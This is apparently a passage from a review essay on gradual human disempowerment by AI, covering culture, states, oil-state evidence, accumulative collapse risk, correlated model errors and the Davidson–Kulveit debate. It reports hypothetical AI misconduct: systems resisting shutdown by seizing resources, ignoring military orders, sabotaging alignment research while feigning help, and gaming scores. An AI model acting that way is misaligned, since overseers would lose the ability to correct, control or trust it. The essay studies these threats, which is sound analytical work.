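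In his February 2026 essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit calls most economic modelling of the period after general AI irrelevant or misleading. He objects that economists change a few parameters and assume that society's structure stays much the same. The criticism is fair where the models take property for granted. Forethought compares human workers to Italians, who earn less than the rest of the world combined but more than they would if nobody else existed. But Italians also have courts and police to protect what they own, and models of wages cannot show whether states would go on protecting people who contribute almost nothing to them.

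### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs, art and media as things that compete to spread from person to person. Some, such as a good recipe, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But they all need living people to hold them and pass them on, and this has limited the harm they can do. A sect that persuaded its followers to stop farming might win converts for a few years, but the followers would go hungry, and neighbouring villages that had ignored the sect would outlast them.

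AI systems could keep a creed alive even after it ruined its human followers, by writing the sermons, recruiting new followers and discussing the doctrine among themselves. Tom Davidson, who argues that owners of capital would keep more control than Kulveit and colleagues allow, still calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. People slowly learned to be wary of spam and addictive games, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could test and refine persuasive ideas faster than societies learn to resist them.

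Their only example of an idea that spreads through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually take steps to suppress the character. It also spread mostly because people found it entertaining and shared it. Sydney shows that machines can preserve and reproduce a cultural pattern, but it is far from a culture that needs no human audience.

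The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Their arts are in some ways more vibrant than ever and reach further through digital media, but their cultures have become marginal within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI systems produced most new stories, arguments and fashions. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would use people as a resource in cultural conflicts that those people could not understand.

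Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous of the three domains because people might not notice the loss. Somebody who can't find work knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so a change in their wants may not feel like a loss. This could well be true, but it is hard to test. If people were content with a culture made by AI systems, Sahoo could regard their contentment as a symptom of the loss, and no survey could prove otherwise. People's values have also changed enormously without AI. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that modern Western ideas of individual freedom would have baffled most earlier societies.

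The old protection, the slow disappearance of communities ruined by their ideologies, was also never strong. Ideologies have killed millions of people before the societies that held them failed or gave them up. People have also protected themselves deliberately, through schools, criticism and reform. If those efforts mattered more, AI would remove a weaker safeguard than the argument suggests. But AI could weaken those efforts too, if AI systems did most of the teaching and criticism.

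### States

Most governments get much of their money by taxing what their citizens earn, and they also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that these needs helped make states more inclusive, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his work. A government that wants skilled workers has reason to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on people who may refuse to fire on a crowd or to defend the palace against it.

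AI could weaken all of these ties. The government could tax AI companies instead of workers. Drones and automated surveillance could replace many police officers and soldiers, and software that interprets the law would not use discretion to help a desperate family. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that makes a similar case, argues that replacing human labour gives a society less reason to care about people in general, a danger that goes beyond inequality between people.

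In the milder version, crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve, and people still vote. But the state can predict and prevent protests, and politicians gain little by making concessions to voters who pay little tax and fill few government jobs. In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats citizens as a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand without AI. Both versions assume that the state needs little from people beyond their votes. Oil-producing countries offer a partial test of whether votes alone are enough.

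### What oil states can show

A rentier state lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states become more independent of their citizens, because people who pay no tax take less part in politics and rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in a position paper on taxing AI, but add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens' comfort while giving them little say. The error matters because being comfortable without having influence is close to relative disempowerment, which is why these two countries are relevant.

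Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil harms democracy. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) had followed individual countries over time and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Haber and Menaldo suspected that earlier studies had gone wrong by comparing different countries with one another. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross) re-examined their data and concluded that they might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980.

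Andersen and Ross's explanation fits the argument about AI fairly well. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then captured that money, and oil helped them resist democracy only after that. If AI profits work the same way, their effect on democracy would depend on how much of the money reaches the government without going to its citizens first.

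Other researchers remain unconvinced. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) attributes the apparent global pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools earlier studies, finds a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide but large differences between regions and kinds of institutions. Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* concludes that researchers may be further from agreement than a decade or more earlier.

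The most relevant evidence for today's democracies is more reassuring. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Oil usually damaged democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Oil seems to help rulers avoid becoming accountable more than it helps them escape existing accountability.

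But Norway still needs its citizens, who staff its ministries, police and army, and most of whom work and pay taxes. Oil replaces one thing a state needs from its people, whereas AI in this scenario would replace several at once. The evidence from oil states therefore makes the mechanism believable for governments that are already authoritarian. It cannot show what would happen to an established democracy that needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their service, because no such country has existed.

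### Pensioners and welfare states

Pensioners look like a counterexample to the third claim, because rich democracies spend enormous sums on them even though they have stopped working. Some writers fear that older voters run the economy for their own benefit at the expense of the young. A reply in The Political Quarterly found only mixed evidence for this in Britain and called pensioners' relative prosperity a significant political achievement. If votes and organisation can secure this prosperity for people who no longer work, perhaps they could do the same for everybody.

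The example of pensioners is weaker than it looks because they live among people who work. They paid taxes for decades, many have children in jobs, and nearly every worker expects to retire. A government that abandoned pensioners would anger the workers whose taxes and services it needs. The example shows that one group can live well without working while another group works, but not what would happen if nobody worked.

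Welfare states also support people who have never been able to work and never will be. Neither economic exchange nor fear of strikes explains this well. Voters and officials evidently act partly out of a sense of what people deserve. Kulveit and colleagues say little about such motives in their account of states, which concentrates on what governments need. But these motives affect what the state does through the people who vote, draft the budget and run the benefits office. Moral concern could replace economic need as a reason for states to support people only if those who felt it still controlled what the state did.

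### Remedies that shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution stops serving people, others will not necessarily correct it, because the links between institutions are "agnostic to human values". The state could tax an economy that no longer serves people, and public opinion could turn against a government that no longer does, but the same kinds of influence can also work against people. Money can buy honest journalism or misleading advertising. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Governments have used their control of information to justify seizing their citizens' property.

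Solving a problem in one domain may also worsen problems in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody a generous income. People can keep buying things, which solves the problem of demand. But citizens now depend on the government for nearly everything, while the government no longer needs their taxes and depends on them for very little. The arrangement relies on the state staying benevolent when it has less reason to be. An official who wanted to silence a troublesome group could threaten to stop its payments.

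Other remedies have the same flaw. A government could protect people from manipulative AI media by regulating what AI systems may say, but this would give it more control over what its critics can say. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help keep it accountable, but would also make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters.

A tax on AI use could restore a little of governments' former dependence on people. Irwin and colleagues propose one that providers would pay as a percentage, say 10%, of what they charge for tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for. It would apply only to final consumption, not to sales of AI services between businesses. A government that relied on the tax would therefore want people to have money to spend, though the dependence would be weak if most of that money came from the government itself. Irwin and colleagues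 want countries to pass such a tax early, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

The paper's argument about links between institutions has a gap, however. Nothing in the links themselves favours decay, so they should be able to spread improvement just as easily. For example, voters could tax AI profits and use the money to support newspapers, which could then expose any politician who tried to abolish the tax.

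Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same incentives operate in every domain. Companies save money by replacing people, and governments fear falling behind rivals that do so. Individuals have their own reasons, such as wanting a companion who is always patient. Rules that restrain AI sacrifice some of its benefits, so people gain more by evading stricter rules. This is the stronger part of their case, because if there is pressure to replace people in all three domains, it will be harder to use any one of them to correct the others.

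But replacing people also creates opponents. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and politicians can win office by promising to protect them. Whether this opposition outweighs the pressure to replace people may depend on how early people act. While the state still needs their taxes and work, they can bargain for a permanent share of AI profits. Later generations might lack that bargaining power and have to rely on the government's goodwill.

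## Gradual weakening that ends in a breakdown

In most of the scenarios so far, society keeps running while people lose their say in it. But slow change could also leave a society so fragile that it collapses suddenly. Suppose a hospital can work from paper records for three days if its computers fail. It then hands prescriptions, staff rosters and test results to AI systems, and stops practising with paper because the systems rarely fail. After a few years, it could work from paper for only six hours. No outage so far has lasted more than four hours, so patients have noticed the shorter queues but not the greater risk.

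The hospital has lost resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, extends this idea to civilisation as a whole. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. The risk is accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually study disinformation and job losses separately from extinction, but on this view such harms could become existential in combination.

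### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment she calls "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds, and each success makes the next attempt easier. Forgeries become so good that people can't verify a news report or even a message from a friend. Criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. People who assume somebody is always watching stop voicing dissent, which weakens public debate further.

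The economy is fragile too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporate resistance to taxes has kept a basic income from making up the loss. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.

The trigger is a cyberattack that cuts power across three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. After years of disinformation, they distrust officials and one another, so attempts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors used to be minor, perform worse in the turmoil. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

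Kasirzadeh claims that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but this trigger, a blackout affecting billions of people, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The earlier harms do contribute, since the hijacked devices help make the attack possible and distrust obstructs the repairs. But to isolate the effect of accumulated harms, the scenario would need a shock that today's world could survive and the world of 2040 could not.

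*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes more generally how one harm worsens another. A polycrisis is a set of harms that do more damage together than separately. Bales argues that AI could produce one by reducing society's capacity to respond to anything else. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated attacks use up money and staff, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix the problems. Disinformation makes it harder for everybody else to agree on what the problems are.

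Bales sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defence against cyberattacks, to examine how badly things could go. The argument therefore makes it plausible that harms could compound, but does not show whether they would compound faster than AI could help people cope.

### A cascade of automated failures

Christiano described a related ending in the second part of *What failure looks like*. By this stage, some of the AI systems in use seek influence, though they mostly behave well. A few fail early. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources when officials try to shut it down. People deal with these cases but keep automating, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed at once.

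Christiano calls such an event a correlated automation failure. He expected it to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems fail because the situation is unlike anything in their training. Their failures change conditions further, which makes other systems fail, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. Influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating once existing institutions look likely to fall, because they then gain more by securing influence over whatever comes next. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

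Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen without any AI system having aims of its own. People could launch the attack on the power grids, and the AI systems would only have to malfunction. If the survivors restored power, they would not have to compete with AI systems for control, whereas in Christiano's version they would share the world with sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Reliable alignment would therefore remove the worst part of Christiano's ending, but a hospital that cannot work without its computers would still be vulnerable to blackouts.

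He also thought people could lose control in this way without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and that the systems they would use to respond ignore them too.

### Do AI systems fail together?

A backup is useful only if it keeps working when the main system fails. If a hospital has two systems that each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If every failure comes from a shared flaw, both will be down on one day in 100.

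*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital that buys its backup from a second supplier may therefore get less protection than it expects, and more accurate models may not solve the problem.

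Some of this agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. If ten students miss the same exam question, it may have been hard, or one teacher may have taught them all the same mistake. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data and adjusted for difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed less than expected. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' mistakes. When they examined only OpenAI's models, these hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated shared mistakes as signs of hard questions. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models.

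If both systems fail on the same patient, the hospital has no working backup, whether the case was hard or the systems had learned the same mistake. The cause matters more for judging whether AI has made the hospital less safe, because human doctors also tend to fail on hard cases.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But the measure probably overstates the similarity. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1.

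Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, and called the problem "built but not yet activated". But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because they were more accurate than the models were.

Copies of a single model add even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

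Together, these results make it plausible that models share blind spots. But the results come from older models answering questions, and provide little evidence about whether systems that run power grids or hospitals would cause one another to fail. Christiano's cascade requires each failure to make others more likely, which researchers cannot observe by giving models the same test questions.

### What systems analysis adds

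Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. She follows a disturbance through four stages. It starts in one part of the system, spreads through connections, grows through feedback, and pushes the whole system past a threshold into a different state. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

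Engineers can use this kind of analysis to calculate how much extra load each line in a power grid must carry when another fails. They can explain why a fault that is harmless on a mild night may black out a region on a hot afternoon, and where extra capacity would prevent it. Nobody has comparable figures for a society's trust or its political institutions. Kasirzadeh explains how a collapse could unfold but leaves locating the thresholds to other work, so her analysis cannot yet show how close any society is to collapse. She says researchers still need to build dynamic models, check them against history and run simulations.

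Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points but little attention to infrastructure or to how people would act. Kasirzadeh does discuss infrastructure and doesn't invent probabilities. But Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her feedback loops only increase the risk and that she leaves out people who might resist. Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries, but she assumes that fragility keeps rising overall.

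The claim that the collapse would be permanent also needs more support. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most economies recovered, and the connections that spread the disruption also helped distribute vaccines. Covid is therefore poor evidence that the damage would last.

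### Do shocks prompt repair?

A society that repairs itself after each shock may never reach the threshold. In the commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh draws heavily on Kasirzadeh and uses financial crises to explain why the repairs might not happen. For decades, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages did little harm and gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the system could no longer absorb a shock. Christiano similarly worried that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting.

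Vredenburgh adds that caution may fail even if people understand the danger. Each new use of AI brings clear benefits and adds very little risk, so a government that judges them one at a time could approve them all, even if it would have rejected them as a package.

But the banking example also offers some hope. After the financial crisis, central banks used stress tests much more, to estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. The crisis did enormous damage, but governments could rescue banks and write new rules because their treasuries and legislatures still worked. A collapse would therefore be unrecoverable only if the institutions that make repairs had weakened too. Bales explains how that could happen, but also notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduced other harms. The timing probably matters a great deal, because an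 accident that would strengthen healthy institutions might overwhelm them after ten years of crises.

### Signs of falling resilience

The number of AI incidents is a poor measure of resilience. Incidents could become more common while organisations recover from them faster, or stay rare while fragility grows, as in the hospital. Better evidence of declining resilience would be that similar outages take longer to repair, or that fewer employees can do the work by hand. Research on tipping points in nature, some of which Kasirzadeh cites, looks for a similar sign, because some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Researchers can also measure variety. A food and water specialist interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warned that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technique become less resilient, and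 recommended a range of crops and methods.

Even a clear decline would be hard to blame on AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that gradual harms often leave no single event to investigate and usually have several possible causes. If hospitals that use AI began to recover more slowly from cyberattacks, the cause might be staff shortages rather than AI. To find out, researchers would have to spend years comparing similar hospitals that used AI to different degrees. The paper also notes that a later intervention can correct a harmful pattern, so a worsening trend would not show that collapse was coming.

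Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI, similar to stress tests for banks. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for one morning a year, with doctors standing by, and time how long staff take to get care back to normal. Kasirzadeh and Christiano most fear power, markets and communications failing together, but no country can test for that by switching them all off at once.

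## The view that power would go to a few people, not to AI

In most of the scenarios so far, people in general lose control. Tom Davidson, who also writes about how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks a few people would probably keep it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he published in August 2025 on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argues that the convincing versions of their scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. In the factory clinic example, the workers lose their bargaining power once robots replace them, but the owner keeps the factory and gains the robots. Davidson can imagine everybody losing power even with aligned AI, but he guesses this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

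Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar objection in a comment on the original paper. He doubted that people would lose control if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost, though he did "worry about human power grabs". He hadn't read the paper in detail, and later described his comment as just a pointer to older arguments. But one of the paper's authors called it an obvious objection that they had not directly addressed. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt guessed that the authors expected people to lose control even if everybody had an AI system that served them faithfully. One of them confirmed that they did, but wasn't certain that they were right.

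Some of the disagreement is about what counts as aligned. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, denied that his argument needs misalignment in the usual sense. He called a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson answered that he worried much less about gradual disempowerment by systems aligned in this sense than about AI that seeks power. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought that relying on misalignment was not much of a weakness in the argument, because today's systems are already misaligned.

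### How most people could lose power

Davidson accepts that states and companies might care less about people they no longer need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names this danger after the resource curse of oil states. Owners and rulers would be much safer than everyone else, because they would still have the machines.

*Extreme Power Concentration*, a later overview of the problem, explains that so few people would gain because nearly everybody can work, but a much smaller group owns most of the capital. Competition between AI companies would not change this, because profits that move from an AI laboratory to a chipmaker still go to owners of capital. Freely available AI models would help only partly, since running them on a large scale requires hardware from a handful of suppliers.

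Holding on to power would take fewer people too. Someone planning a coup today has to win over soldiers who might refuse and officials who might stall, and each of them wants to know what the others will do. Loyal AI agents would remove this difficulty. The overview suggests restoring some of that difficulty, for instance by requiring several parties to authorise important actions, or by building AI systems that obey both the law and their operator. Drago and Laine want to bring institutions closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful.

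But the intelligence curse does not require a coup. Davidson describes owners and officials who let markets and cultural change take their course while everyone else loses influence. He worries more about a coup, which he thinks would concentrate power even further.

### Who receives the machines' income

In the earlier example of a fast-growing machine economy, people's share of income fell to about a tenth. Davidson objects that somebody must receive the other nine-tenths. A robot's earnings go to its owner. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, and by default those owners are human.

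Competition might force an owner to stop supervising her AI systems, because checking their decisions would slow them down. But Davidson sees no reason why it would force her to give up ownership. She could compete by letting the systems make as much money as possible without consulting her, and still keep the money.

Mowshowitz thinks people will not own AI systems in any meaningful sense for long. He expects many people to set them free, because a system that can gather and spend resources on its own will outcompete one that has to wait for human permission. He rejects an assumption he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that humans will own, and therefore control, every AI system. Mowshowitz is right that ownership doesn't guarantee control. But an owner can let a system run a company as it chooses and still keep the shares. For machines to become the real owners, either the law would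 have to let them hold property, or their human owners would have to lose any practical way of collecting the profits.

If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push wages down to what the systems cost to run, since companies can quickly build more computing power. The systems would then have nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax away over half of it. A commenter objected that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run, as some companies do, and would invest the difference. They could also disguise their consumption as business spending to avoid the tax. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to shift towards AI systems' preferences.

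Kulveit's main reply was that shareholders, like people on benefits, would rely on a state that may no longer need them. Davidson pointed out that property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that theft is a greater danger to people who cannot earn, since a pensioner who loses his pension has no wages to live on and may starve.

In 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described how governments might turn against their citizens. If people's only income came from the state, they could get richer only by campaigning for a bigger payment. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had large amounts of free time, a government that allowed as much protest as today's democracies do would collapse, so governments would restrict protest. Much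 later, if land or energy ran short, a family living on an acre could look selfish to a society able to use that land to run perhaps millions of virtual beings. But he told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting a small rent forever.

These replies suggest that ordinary shareholders could lose out, but they do less to undermine Davidson's conclusion. A government that stops protecting pensions may still protect the people who command its police, which would concentrate power in a few people. The reply on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. As another commenter answered, rules like that also favour the few humans who are allowed to invest, and give AI systems no advantage.

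To spread ownership, Davidson suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give everybody some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government deciding every year to redistribute money. The scheme would make people less dependent on the state, but they would still need courts to protect their capital.

### Buyers and makers of culture

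Davidson expects that people who keep their money will also keep control of culture. AI systems may produce most films, songs and arguments, but people would choose which ones to pay for. He grants that some would fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, and thinks TikTok already does this. But he expects that those people would visibly do badly and lose status, and that others would copy those whose choices had helped them flourish.

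Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what buyers want. He wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing debate on Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that make culture and so would control this influence too. But the owners need not care what their systems spread. People already produce clickbait for money, as the reply on Kulveit's behalf noted, and the shareholders of a clickbait company would mostly want more clicks.

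The protection Davidson describes also depends on harm being visible. Neighbours can see that a gambling addict is ruined and decide not to copy him. They would find it much harder to see the harm in a belief that led everybody to give up a little influence each year while getting richer, because nobody would look ruined. One of the paper's authors worried most about a belief of this kind, that it is good to hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could spread this belief even if people had lost no money, but he thought the handover would be dangerous mainly if the AI systems were misaligned.

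### Would leaders see their own loss coming?

Davidson could not see how the few people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies, including Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would all lose power. If developers had solved alignment, each leader could ask a truthful AI adviser whether the current course would end in disaster. The leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Greenblatt similarly thought that very powerful people would probably ask for advice before the organisations they ran had deluded them. He thought that even without any agreement, shareholders and officials who looked after their own power would mostly keep it.

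Kulveit replied that people nominally in charge often serve their institution more than it serves them. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the government as an institution, the president and ministers might only approve what the systems had decided. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked why officials would not notice and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state would ignore its formal duty to protect its people.

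Kulveit's point is most convincing when applied to a single leader. Constitutions are designed to stop a president from redirecting the tax office at will, and similar rules could stop a president from redirecting its AI systems. But a legislature can change what a tax office does, so Kulveit has to explain why a majority of legislators who wanted to change the AI systems would fail.

Leaders might also ignore good advice. One of the paper's authors wondered why a truthful AI adviser would fare better than human advisers, when political leaders regularly appoint or listen to bad ones. An AI system that satisfies unwise people's wishes will not make them wise, a pattern the researcher Steven Byrnes calls the conservation of wisdom. A minister who wants to hear that her policy is working can choose a system that tells her so. Davidson thought this was more likely to deprive people of a better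 future than to get everybody killed, because even a foolish minister would want to know about a threat to everyone's lives.

Even leaders who understood the danger might fail to agree. Suppose two AI companies would save $10 billion between them by slowing down. They could split the gain equally, or the company in the lead could demand $8 billion because it was giving up more. Either split would leave both better off than a race, but there is no obvious rule for deciding which is fair, and each could hold out for more. One of the paper's authors gave this as a further reason why elites might not coordinate. In a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, an author said the important question was whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everybody gets smarter together. Better diplomats, for example, might end an arms race or just make cleverer threats.

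Davidson's opponents also think leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain. Someone might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards, and rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up. In another exchange, a critic of Greenblatt's view imagined two teams of people and AI systems, where only the more powerful team would survive the week. Team A told its AI to become as powerful as possible, and team B did the same but insisted that its people stay in charge. The critic expected team A to survive, but with its people no longer in power.

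This example works only if keeping people in charge puts team B at a large disadvantage, as waiting for human approval might well do. But an AI system that reliably served its owners could act at full speed and give them the winnings afterwards, and Greenblatt thought delegation was fine as long as people ultimately got to spend the profits. One of the paper's authors expects reliable systems to perform much worse than unreliable ones. If so, competition could push people towards misaligned AI even after developers had learned to build aligned AI. That is a serious possibility, but misalignment would then be part of the explanation, as Davidson said it would be in the convincing versions.

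### Kings who kept their titles

Duvenaud uses history to argue that people can lose power while keeping their titles and property. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Kulveit adds the example of the British tax office, which still collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a lot of say over what it collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say over it.

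A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II also defied it, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. After the American colonies had rebelled and French revolutionaries had executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up most of their remaining power because they understood that the alternative was revolution. The equivalent for AI would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and other governments then surrendering peacefully, which resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual loss of influence.

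The critic is probably right about the kings. Charles I had warnings but lost because his opponents had an army, and AI systems that never sought power would not raise one. The aristocrats are a better example for Duvenaud, since industrialists overtook them largely by getting richer. But a landowner with an AI adviser as good as any industrialist's could have invested in factories. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, as the kings did to parliaments, so neither case shows humans as a whole losing power.

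Another commenter offered an explanation that better supports Duvenaud's argument. Medieval kings depended on powerful nobles, who tolerated a king because his court could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. Kings who gathered more power undermined the reason for having a king. If being useful protected kings, a president who only approved AI systems' decisions might lose that protection, just as workers would.

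The dispute over kings also bears on culture. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of them persuaded aristocrats to share power even when no revolution threatened. AI systems could similarly persuade people to give up theirs. Someone replied in the same thread that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because no writer on its own side was nearly as witty. If AI made wit easy to produce, groups that favoured human control might run only 1% of the systems producing content and still make content about as entertaining as the rest. Readers could then choose the message they preferred. This assumes that people would see both kinds of content, but the companies that decide what people see might have other priorities.

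### Would moderate misalignment last?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks if AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Well-aligned systems would help people keep control, and badly misaligned ones would pose a risk of takeover. He doubts that the intermediate case would last, much as Shulman doubted that a half-controlled society could.

While people were gradually losing influence, they could assign millions of superintelligent AI systems to alignment research. Davidson imagines these systems working for years and thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. At that speed, a million systems would do 300 million years' worth of human thinking in three years. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they were too misaligned for that,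 they might be sabotaging the research while pretending to help, which is the familiar scenario of power-seeking AI.

Davidson also considers systems that neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds. They do whatever earns a good score and make no effort to hide the result. He thinks people would probably notice, because nothing would stop them from improving their checks. Their attempts to fix the problem might succeed, or might produce systems that seek power instead. He accepts that moderate misalignment could still persist.

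The objection is strong if people can recognise good alignment research. But a system trained to please its evaluators could write reassuring papers, and if Christiano's argument about proxies is right, producing a huge number of them quickly would probably not help much. Davidson himself suggests that alignment might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and their work more complex, and that even millions of capable researchers could fall behind. Companies might also learn how to build truthful systems and then decide not to sell them.

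### Competition and convenient beliefs

In the strongest opposing case Davidson could construct, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller companies adapt the leading companies' systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they pursue some goals that are worthless to humans. People who use the systems still get ahead of people who don't, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing.

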